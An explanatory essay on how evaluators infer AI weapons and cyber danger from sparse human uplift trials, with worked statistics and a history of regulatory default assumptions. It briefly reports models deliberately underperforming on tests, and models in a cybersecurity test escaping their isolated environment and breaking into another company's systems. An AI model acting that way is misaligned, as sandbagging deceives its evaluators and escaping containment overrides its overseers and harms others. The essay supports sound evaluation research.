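# Default Assumptions for Extrapolating from Sparse Data in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI

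## From a test result to a claim about danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could help someone cause serious harm, or could cause it with little human help. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, evaluators mostly look at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, attacks on computer networks, and whether a system can carry out AI research by itself. The direct experiment would be to give the system to people who want to build a weapon and count how many succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators measure something safer and infer the danger from the result.

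### The tests and the decisions that depend on them

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which evaluators score an AI system without any human user. New outside evaluators will probably start with automated tests like this, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). A high score on a biology benchmark does not show whether an untrained person could use the same knowledge.

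That further question is about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools the person would otherwise have. The comparison is essential because a search engine also gives access to chemistry textbooks. Organizations use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the research institute RAND, which counts any gain in human performance from AI access, with the British government's AI institute, which uses the term for bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one version of a model to the next.

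A human uplift trial is an experiment that assigns people to work with or without an AI system and compares their results. The assignment is usually random, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. The group without the AI (the control group) typically keeps basic internet access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that this makes the comparison less clean now that search engines have AI built in. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term "human uplift trial" a misnomer because a trial can find that the AI doesn't improve results or even worsens them. They interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials.

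Participants in these trials work on a stand-in for making weapons, a harmless or lawful task that needs some of the same skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of synthesising a pharmaceutical and growing low-risk bacteria.

Developers run many of these tests on their own models before release. Universities, independent research institutes and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run others. A developer often first checks whether a new model scores below an older one it has already judged safe to release. For models that do not, the Frontier Model Forum describes two more demanding kinds of assessment. In one, evaluators test for a specific skill whose absence experts believe holds would-be attackers back. In the other, they simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish, with and without the model.

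Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer or regulator sets in advance and at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compared the policies that six large developers had published as of May 2025 and found variations on one criterion: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The developers left the meaning of "significantly" to judgement. Amazon's policy, for example, uses the term "material uplift", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the policy does not specify what counts as material.

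The developers also used different baselines. Anthropic measured against the online resources of 2023, OpenAI against the tools of 2021, and Amazon against whatever was publicly available at the time of the test. If the baseline moves forward with ordinary tools, each new model may seem to add little even while the absolute ability of an assisted novice keeps rising. A baseline fixed to one year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic over time.

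A developer that finds a model above a threshold may add filters that block harmful requests, restrict who can use the model, or hold it back. It may also take such steps when it is unsure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, although Bengio and colleagues recount that its tests had not shown this definitively. Ruling this out means showing with enough confidence that a system is below the threshold, which is much harder than failing to find a danger. Legislators rely on the tests too. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

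### Reading one small trial

In a hypothetical trial, 200 novices attempt a stand-in laboratory task. Of the 100 who work without AI, 5 succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 who work with it.

The risk ratio is one success rate divided by the other, here 10 per cent over 5 per cent, or 2. The risk difference is one rate minus the other, here 5 percentage points. Statisticians use "risk" to mean only the proportion of people to whom something happens. The same change can look large on one measure and small on the other. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 also has a risk ratio of 2, but the difference is only 0.1 percentage points. A rise from 40 per cent to 45 per cent has the same 5-point difference as the invented trial, but a ratio of only 1.125.

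Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the main measure of uplift, partly because it has no units, so evaluators can compare tasks scored in different ways. The ratio is undefined when nobody in the control group succeeds, because the divisor is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such a result as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible. That interpretation needs care in a small trial, because a control group of 50 with a true success rate of 2 per cent would have no successes more than a third of the time.

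Both figures from the invented trial are estimates that chance could easily have shifted, and a confidence interval shows by how much. For the risk difference, the usual approximation uses a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100), or about 3.7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −2.3 to +12.3 points. The same interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.6. The result is therefore consistent with anything from an AI system that makes novices somewhat worse at the task to one that makes them five times as likely to succeed.

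The "95 per cent" means that if evaluators repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true value. People often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in this particular interval.

A credible interval does have that second meaning, but the analyst must first state how plausible each possible value is (the prior), before updating it with the data. Someone who treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible in each group gets a 95 per cent credible interval of about −2.5 to +12.6 points for the difference, and a roughly 90 per cent probability that the AI helps at all. A more sceptical analyst might start with a bell-shaped prior centred on no difference, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With data from the same 200 people, that analyst gets an interval of about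 −2.6 to +6.5 points, which almost halves the top of the range. The choice of prior therefore affects the answer even before the analyst considers how the stand-in task relates to a weapon.

### The chain of inference

Even a very large trial with a precise result would describe volunteers doing a harmless task. To get from test results to a claim about danger, an evaluator has to connect five things:

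1. the AI system's score on a benchmark;
2. what a person in a trial achieves with the system's help;
3. what a real attacker would achieve with the same help;
4. whether that attacker would complete the whole harmful act;
5. the expected harm to society, which is the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.

Evaluators have many benchmark scores but few trials measuring how well people perform with a model's help, because trials are slow and expensive. To learn how scores relate to assisted performance, they would need both for many of the same models. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large trial can take months to plan, run and analyse, while developers improve their models from week to week. Each new model also requires a new group of participants. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that a developer may even alter a model partway through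 a trial without announcing it, so that early and late participants use different systems. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a statistical formula to predict uplift from benchmark scores, with trials as spot checks, but fitting the formula would first require a good number of trials. The scores themselves are also unreliable. A model may score too high because it saw the questions in training, or too low because the testers failed to draw out its full ability or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers have observed in experiments.

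A trial differs from a real attack in both the people and the task. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints are different. Anthropic's 2025 threshold was based on an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend, whereas a trial participant may have a day or a week. Attackers may also be better or worse at using AI than the volunteers were, and a model that stays on the market for years will have users with years of practice. As for the task, nobody has results for the same people on both the stand-in and the real one, because research on actual weapons work could break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators can usefully check whether a stand-in task predicts performance on similar harmless tasks, but this does not measure how well it predicts performance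 on the harmful task. Secrecy further limits the evidence. Governments classify relevant data, particularly about other states' use of AI, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees.

An attacker has to succeed at more than one difficult task to carry out an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out a sequence for chemical and biological weapons that starts with choosing an agent and target and continues through getting materials, production, weaponization and deployment. The attacker must also stay safe and evade defences along the way. Suppose AI doubles the success rate at production from 5 to 10 per cent, as in the invented trial, and everything else goes right one time in fifty with or without AI.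 The chance of a complete attack then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The risk ratio is still 2, but the risk difference has fallen from 5 percentage points to 0.1. The one-in-fifty figure is also invented, and nobody has a well-measured figure to replace it. Ethics and law forbid a full rehearsal, completed attacks are too few to yield success rates, and the agencies that investigate failed plots publish little of what they learn.

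The missing figure also depends on who the attacker is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A state laboratory has materials, equipment and trained staff, while a novice has almost none of these, so the same advice from an AI system brings the two to very different heights. Researchers also have to restrict a trial to one or a few ways of doing harm to keep it manageable, and finding no uplift for those does not rule out uplift for the others.

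Going from a completed act to expected harm also requires estimating how many people would try, how many of them would try only because AI made it look feasible, and how bad a success would be. Mass-casualty biological attacks are too rare to estimate a reliable yearly rate from the historical record. Cyberattacks are common, but Bengio and colleagues caution that it is seldom possible to tell confidently from incident reports whether AI or something else is behind a trend. Defenders also use AI, which may offset some of the harm.

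The chain is shorter for some cyberattacks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were not helping a human attacker, so an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people, would not have measured this ability. All five stages apply to biological weapons, because somebody still has to obtain materials and work with them physically.

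An evaluator who has to advise on a release must make assumptions about the links that have not been measured. An evaluator who applies a result from students directly to terrorists assumes that both groups benefit equally, and one who calls a model safe because a trial found no clear effect on one stand-in task assumes much more. Regulators of chemicals and radiation faced a similar question about what to assume without data long before AI developers did. They use default assumptions, which they adopt in advance as general policy and keep until specific evidence justifies replacing them.

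## What human trials have found, and what small trials cannot exclude

The less human trials have settled, the more evaluators have to rely on default assumptions. The trials show that novices answer difficult biology questions better with AI. It is much less clear whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, and most of the public evidence on that comes from one trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

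### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 participants had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices, including AI summaries in search engines.

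Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques. For each task they received a goal and had to find a method, then pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The five tasks were a pipetting exercise, cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), DNA assembly, production of a harmless virus, and a measurement task. The middle three formed the core series, which stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

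Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance as the number of people who completed all three core tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The p-value was 0.759, above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If AI made no difference, chance would still give the AI group a result at least this good about three times in four.

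The results for the separate tasks look a little better for AI, but the intervals are wide, especially where few people succeeded.

| Outcome in the Active Site trial | Risk ratio (AI group over internet group) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting exercise | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| DNA assembly | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
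| Production of a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measurement task | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Cell culture gives the strongest evidence of a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (p = 0.025), though I would not rely heavily on that p-value. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

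The researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests at the 0.05 level have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. Analysing only the people who kept attending also loses some of the protection of random assignment, even though equal numbers remained in each group.

Few people finished, so Hong and colleagues also tracked how far everyone got. They divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and 21 of these were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. Under a statistical model of this progress, the probability that AI helped was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. The 21 steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Some early steps also required very little, such as starting the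 task or requesting materials, even the wrong ones. In DNA assembly, the AI group sent in its first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell, while the internet group increasingly believed that a model would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so more skilled users might have gained more. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly for this reason and partly because models have improved since mid-2025.

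### Computer-based tasks, a pilot and the developers' own trials

On computer-based tasks the effect is much larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were "4.16 times more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it, where odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, a risk ratio of about 3.4 and a risk difference of about 12 percentage points.

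Novices with AI beat the internet-only group on seven of the eight benchmarks. The two groups scored about the same on the eighth, a virology design problem for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the assisted novices also beat experts who had no AI, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On one benchmark the best model scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253, so the novices were discarding correct answers or failing to obtain them.

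Ten people without a science background answered the questions on six of the benchmarks, switching between AI and no AI from task to task. The sample is still only ten people, however many questions they answered, and another ten might perform differently. Most of those working on the written tasks were also paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can dramatically affect performance in such trials, and weak incentives may have hurt the group without AI more because it had to do more of the work itself.

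Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between Zhang and colleagues' result and Active Site's. The top of Active Site's interval for the core sequence is a 2.6-fold increase, below the 3.4-fold increase that Zhang and colleagues observed. The difference in tasks is the more likely reason. Participants can copy a model's correct answer into a form, but lab work takes sterile technique and the ability to see whether cells are healthy, which they cannot copy. Hong and colleagues add that novices often cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

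*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller laboratory trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI finished and one person without it did. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without.

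The risk ratio is therefore 3, 1.33 or 1.5, depending on the outcome. Even the first-attempt result is weak evidence. If four of ten people succeed, a random division into two groups of five puts at least three of the four in the AI group about 26 per cent of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

Developers also run trials, some of them with experts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a 33-participant trial in which PhD-level biologists planned work for a catastrophic biological scenario. Participants with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The company's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports a 1.97-fold improvement for experts on a virology planning task.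 These results suggest that AI helps experts too, but the trials tested written plans, not the ability to carry them out.

Most earlier public studies also tested only planning and finding information. In 2024, RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI, and OpenAI found small, non-significant gains among 50 experts and 50 students. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies several times.

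Public results from human trials on cyberattacks are scarce. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Paskov and colleagues, draws on interviews with practitioners, some of whom had run trials in cybersecurity. But the public evidence on hacking comes mainly from automated tests in which a model attacks a practice network. These tests do not measure uplift because they have no human user.

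### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. It rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect. It also depends on how many participants succeed, which limited the power of the Active Site trial.

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They needed about 75 people per group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters expected 12 and 27 per cent, which would have required about 115 per group by the same method. Only 9 of the 153 participants finished, far fewer than either prediction implied.

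Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards, using the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6 per cent, that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. An effect of that size would nearly double the success rate, to about 12.4 per cent. The trial would have missed an odds ratio of 3 about one time in four.

A standard approximation gives the number of people per group needed to detect a change from a success rate p₁ to a rate p₂:

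n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ comes from the significance threshold and z₂ from the desired power. They are 1.96 and 0.84 at the usual settings of a two-sided 0.05 threshold and 80 per cent power. By this formula, detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent takes about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

A developer that wants to rule out a doubling needs an even larger trial. It must show that the top of the confidence interval for the risk ratio is below 2. If AI made no difference and 6.6 per cent of each group succeeded, a trial would need about 460 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this. That is 920 novices in total, about six times as many as Active Site recruited.

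Trials in which nobody succeeds are also easy to misread. Suppose that none of the 77 people in the AI group had completed the core sequence. If each had a true chance p of success, the probability that all 77 would fail is (1 − p)⁷⁷, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 3.8 per cent. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After no successes among n people, the upper 95 per cent limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by n, which for 77 people is 3.9 per cent, or about one novice in 26.

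A trial would need 300 people and no successes to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1 per cent. The shortcut is inaccurate for very small groups, but the full calculation works. If all five people in a group fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent.

In the real trial, four people with AI succeeded. A 95 per cent interval for the success rate among those with AI runs from about 2 to 13 per cent. An evaluator who wants to know how often novices succeed with AI, regardless of how that compares with using the internet, therefore faces a sixfold range. That range does not account for any differences between the volunteers and real attackers.

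### Borrowing information across tasks

One way to get more out of a small trial is to combine its tasks. An analyst could estimate each task separately, but then each estimate would rest on few successes. Treating all the tasks as one would give a more precise answer, at the cost of assuming that AI helps equally with pipetting and DNA assembly. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. A simplified version has four steps:

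1. Convert each task's risk ratio to a logarithm, so that a doubling and a halving are equally far from no effect, and calculate its standard error, s.
2. Assume that the true effects for all the tasks come from a single bell-shaped distribution. Its centre is the average effect, and its standard deviation, τ, describes how much the tasks differ.
3. Estimate the average and τ from all the tasks together, starting from a prior for each.
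4. Replace each task's estimate with a weighted average of its own result and the overall average. The weight on its own result is τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose the average effect is a 1.2-fold improvement and τ is 0.2, so the effects in most tasks are within about 20 per cent of that average. In the Active Site trial, many people succeeded at cell culture, so s was only about 0.13. The cell culture result therefore gets 70 per cent of the weight in its own estimate, which moves from 1.25 to 1.23. Few people succeeded at the measurement task, so s was about 0.52. That result gets 13 per cent of the weight, and the estimate falls from 1.58 to 1.24.

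With a τ of 1, meaning that the tasks differ a great deal, the measurement task's own result would get 78 per cent of the weight, and the task's estimate would be about 1.49. The data are the same in both cases, and only the analyst's belief about how similar the tasks are changes.

Hong and colleagues used a more elaborate model that also allowed for differences in skill between participants. For the core sequence, it gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is in the opposite direction from the raw result of 0.79 because the model draws on all five tasks, and the AI group did better in four of them. For a hypothetical new task of a similar type, the model gave a risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps. The interval for the raw core-sequence result also has an upper limit of 2.62,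 but this is a coincidence, as the two intervals estimate different quantities.

Hong and colleagues conclude that AI's average effect on such tasks is probably modest and that their interval likely excludes increases above 2.62-fold. This is a reasonable reading of their model, but it depends on the tasks resembling one another. If AI helps a lot with a few kinds of laboratory work and very little with the rest, the average over these five tasks is a poor guide to its effect on another. Five tasks are too few to show whether the effect varies this much. The researchers also compared their model, which pools the tasks, with one that estimates each task independently. The pooled model was only slightly better at predicting data left out of the fitting, scoring −309.0 against −310.8, where higher is better.

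The prior on τ matters for the same reason. With hundreds of tasks, the estimate of how much the effects vary would depend largely on the data. With five, a prior that favours small differences pulls the estimates together and narrows the interval for a new task, while a prior that allows large differences widens it. Hong and colleagues describe their priors as "weakly informative", meaning that they discourage extreme values without strongly favouring particular ones. They published their code, so other analysts can try different priors. The pooled estimate stayed broadly similar across the four model structures they compared, which suggests that it does not depend much on the choice of structure, but this comparison does not test the priors.

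The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished. The choice was sensible, but an analysis planned in advance would be stronger evidence because the results could not have influenced it. The model also describes only variation between tasks within one trial. There are no data on how results would change with another laboratory, another group of novices or newer AI, so any allowance for those differences would have to come entirely from the prior.

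### Testing a hypothesis or describing what people do

Researchers disagree about whether uplift trials should test hypotheses at all. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that they should not, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and the outcome is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They would rather record in detail what people do at each stage, including their mistakes and how they respond to the AI's errors. They also want tasks divided into segments, so that researchers can still see how someone who fails an early segment does on later ones.

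While they were designing their own pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observation revealed this error, which a count of successes and failures would not have shown. The error suggests a specific weakness that newer models might overcome. It also suggests a possible safeguard, since a developer could make a model refuse to give operating instructions for common laboratory equipment.

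Small studies easily mislead, which is a reason to test their results formally. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. It also notes that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as those in the original studies. It is even easier to read too much into a vivid observation from five people than into a statistically significant result from fifty.

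The stricter threshold guards against claiming an effect that does not exist, but in safety work, missing a real effect may be the more dangerous mistake. At a threshold of 0.005, detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent would take about 540 people per group instead of 320. Real uplift would more often fail to reach significance, and a hurried reader could mistake that for evidence of safety. *Principles and Guidelines* reduces this risk by asking researchers to report each effect's size with its confidence interval, and to call evidence suggestive or strong rather than significant or non-significant. STREAM similarly calls for a clear statement of what a trial did and did not have the power to show.

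Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the AI group should be about as large as 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1 per cent chance of giving up, that means 100 people. They justify this size as enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1 per cent of the time, but it is not really enough, because there is about a 37 per cent chance that such uplift would not occur in any of the 100 people. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 300 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

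The Active Site trial combined the two approaches by testing a registered hypothesis and recording each participant's steps, searches and conversations with the models. The test could not exclude a doubling of the success rate. The records showed that AI helped people get started but often failed when they needed the right DNA sequence. A developer deciding whether a model is below a capability threshold needs the upper end of the interval. To judge whether the next model might do better, it also needs to know where people got stuck and why.

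## What a default assumption is

US regulators of cancer-causing chemicals worked out the idea of a default assumption in the 1970s and 1980s. They rarely had data on people exposed to small amounts of a chemical. Most of their data came from rats given large amounts, and they had to decide what those results implied about people.

### Why regulators wrote their assumptions down

Four US agencies produced "wildly different risk estimates from the same underlying studies", according to an essay on chemical regulation and AI, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* The agencies were the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The essay attributes the disagreement to differences in extrapolation methods, statistical assumptions and default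 models.

Two assessors can reach different estimates of human risk from the same rat study because of a single assumption. One may assume that a rat and a person face the same risk at the same dose per kilogram of body weight, while the other assumes the same risk at the same dose per unit of body surface. The rat study cannot show which assumption is right. Because surface area rises roughly with the two-thirds power of weight, the second assumption makes people about six times as sensitive per kilogram as the first does, for a 350-gram rat and a 70-kilogram person.

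The agencies also disagreed about whether to estimate risk at all. A 1958 law banned any food additive found to cause cancer, so the FDA had no reason to calculate how much cancer an additive would cause. From 1962, however, the FDA could approve a cancer-causing drug for farm animals if no residue remained in the meat, but chemists kept improving their instruments and eventually found that some residue always remains. In 1973 the FDA first proposed ignoring residues too small for a test to detect, provided the test could detect any residue that posed more than an insignificant risk of cancer. It later revised the proposal and eventually set the threshold for an insignificant risk at a lifetime risk of one in a million. To calculate the risk from a residue, the FDA had to list its assumptions.

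EPA published the first formal cancer guidelines in 1976, in less than a page. In its 1980 rule, which ran to several hundred pages, OSHA rejected calculations of risk at different doses, except for deciding which chemicals to examine first. A court struck down the Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidelines because the public had not had a chance to comment. In 1979 these three agencies and a fourth published a joint document on how to interpret cancer studies, but the group that wrote it disbanded two years later.

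Congress then asked for a study of how agencies assess risk. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. The Council is the operating arm of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The Council's chairman wrote in the covering letter that critics had challenged recent decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde in home insulation, among others. The Red Book concluded that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganising the agencies could not fix.

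### The Red Book's answer

The Red Book divides risk assessment into four stages, which the National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing for Assessment of Environmental Agents* (2006) puts as questions:

1. Hazard identification: what kinds of harm might the substance cause?
2. Dose-response assessment: how large is the risk at different levels of exposure?
3. Exposure assessment: how do people come into contact with the substance, how often and at what levels?
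4. Risk characterization: given that exposure, how probable is the harm, how does it vary between people, and how uncertain is the answer?

Every stage of risk assessment has gaps that data alone do not fill. The National Academies committee proposed a written rule for each gap in its chapter *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*. An inference guideline states in advance which of several scientifically plausible inferences an assessor should draw. Where a guideline prefers one inference, the committee called it the default option, the one chosen under risk assessment policy as "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary".

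By this definition, a default is partly a policy choice, because the agency chooses among scientifically plausible options on policy grounds. It makes that choice once for a whole class of chemicals. Without written guidelines, assessors might make the same choice every time, but outsiders couldn't know what it was or whether it would hold for the next chemical. The American Industrial Health Council, a trade group, also supported the aim of consistent cancer assessments in 1979, although companies were more cautious about what the guidelines should contain.

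A default also needs a rule for when to abandon it. The National Academies committee compared two documents that treated benign tumours in test animals as evidence that a chemical causes cancer. The agencies' joint document of 1979 allowed an exception if there was "definitive evidence" that the chemical could not produce malignant tumours, and left the meaning of "definitive" open. OSHA specified the evidence:

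- at least two well-conducted studies in each of two species of mammal;
- studies that lasted the animals' full lifetime;
- tissue slides available for inspection, with a diagnosis from a qualified pathologist who had examined each one;
- only tumours of a type known not to become malignant, or tumours that were benign when observed, with enough tissue examined to look for any spread.

OSHA's version is predictable and hard to manipulate, but it could exclude a convincing argument that OSHA had not foreseen. The committee preferred flexibility. It made ten proposals, the National Academies' *Recommendations*, under which assessors would use the default unless specific scientific evidence suggests otherwise, and would justify each exception. Independent scientists would then review the justification. The committee also wanted guidelines to include criteria for judging exceptions, so assessors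 would not have complete discretion.

The committee recommended that an agency put its defaults in guidelines that it must follow until it formally revises them, but that companies and citizens remain free to dispute. This is a middle course between a binding regulation, which would prevent anyone from arguing in a later case that a default is wrong, and a mere recommendation, which the agency itself could ignore whenever it liked.

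The Red Book's other main proposal was to keep risk assessment separate from risk management. Assessment means estimating how large a risk is and how sure one can be, while management means deciding what to do about it given cost, law and politics. If officials who want to approve a chemical can also choose how to interpret its rat studies, the assessment may end up supporting a decision they have already made. According to EPA's own history of its risk work, one of its first cancer documents had already recommended analysing health data independently of economic effects.

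The committee advised against putting assessors and decision-makers in separate organisations, although people often take this proposal to mean that. It had surveyed the agencies and found no clear evidence that separating the staff reduced political influence. Separation also has drawbacks, since decision-makers need to hear from assessors how weak the evidence is, and assessors need to know which options are under consideration. The committee relied instead on written assessments, outside review and guidelines fixed in advance. Two agencies could then share one assessment and still regulate a chemical differently because their laws differ.

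Defaults blur the distinction between assessment and management, because they bring policy into the assessment itself. The committee acknowledged this but argued that a general choice, made before anyone knows which chemical or company it will affect, is harder to skew towards a desired result than one made in the middle of a dispute. A 1994 National Academies review, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, supported EPA's use of defaults for a similar reason. It warned that without them, assessors might choose a model based on whether regulating the substance seemed politically feasible. The Academies continued to defend the distinction, including in *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013).

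### When to depart from a default

EPA published its current cancer guidelines, *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment*, in 2005. EPA's notice announcing them, *Carcinogen Risk Assessment*, traces them to the Red Book's call for inference guidelines. The 2005 guidelines contain several major defaults. If a chemical causes tumours in animals, assessors assume that it can cause cancer in people. To convert an oral dose from animals to people, they scale it by body weight to the three-quarters power, which falls between the two assumptions in the rat example above. If they do not know how the chemical causes cancer, they generally assume that risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose falls to zero.

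The 2005 guidelines also changed the order of work. Assessors used to start from the default and ask whether the evidence justified departing from it. Now they first analyse all the relevant evidence and use a default only where the evidence leaves a gap. In principle this gives data more weight, but it can also lengthen assessments, because there is always more evidence to argue about before anyone may use a default.

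To set aside a default about how cancer develops, an assessor needs a well-supported account of the chemical's mode of action, meaning the sequence of biological events that leads to a tumour. Under the guidelines, the assessor must check whether the events occur in the right order, whether they become more common as the dose rises, whether different experiments agree, and whether another mode of action could explain the tumours. The assessor must then consider whether the same events could occur in people.

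Some chemicals have passed this test. They cause kidney tumours in male rats by binding to a protein that male rats produce in large amounts and people do not. The bound protein accumulates in the kidney and damages cells, and the repeated repair leads to tumours. In 1991, the EPA decided not to count such tumours as evidence of human cancer risk. The default that animal tumours predict human cancer still applies to other chemicals, including those that cause kidney tumours in other ways.

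Risk analysts disagree about how much evidence should be needed to displace a default. Wilson (1998), in *Default and Inference Options*, describes two camps. One wants "hard" defaults, which are chosen as a matter of policy to protect health and can be displaced only by a substantial body of evidence. The other wants scientists to identify defaults by consensus, and analysts to replace them with whatever information they have about the case. Wilson finds both positions valid but incomplete. An agency that sets a very high standard may keep using an assumption even after evidence has undermined it, while a very low standard makes it easy for an interested party to displace the default with one favourable study.

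The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) proposed a standard between these, under which EPA should replace a default when the alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible. The alternative does not need proof beyond doubt, but equal plausibility is not enough. Assessors still have to judge what counts as "clearly", so the Council also urged EPA to set specific criteria for the kinds of evidence that would justify departing from particular defaults.

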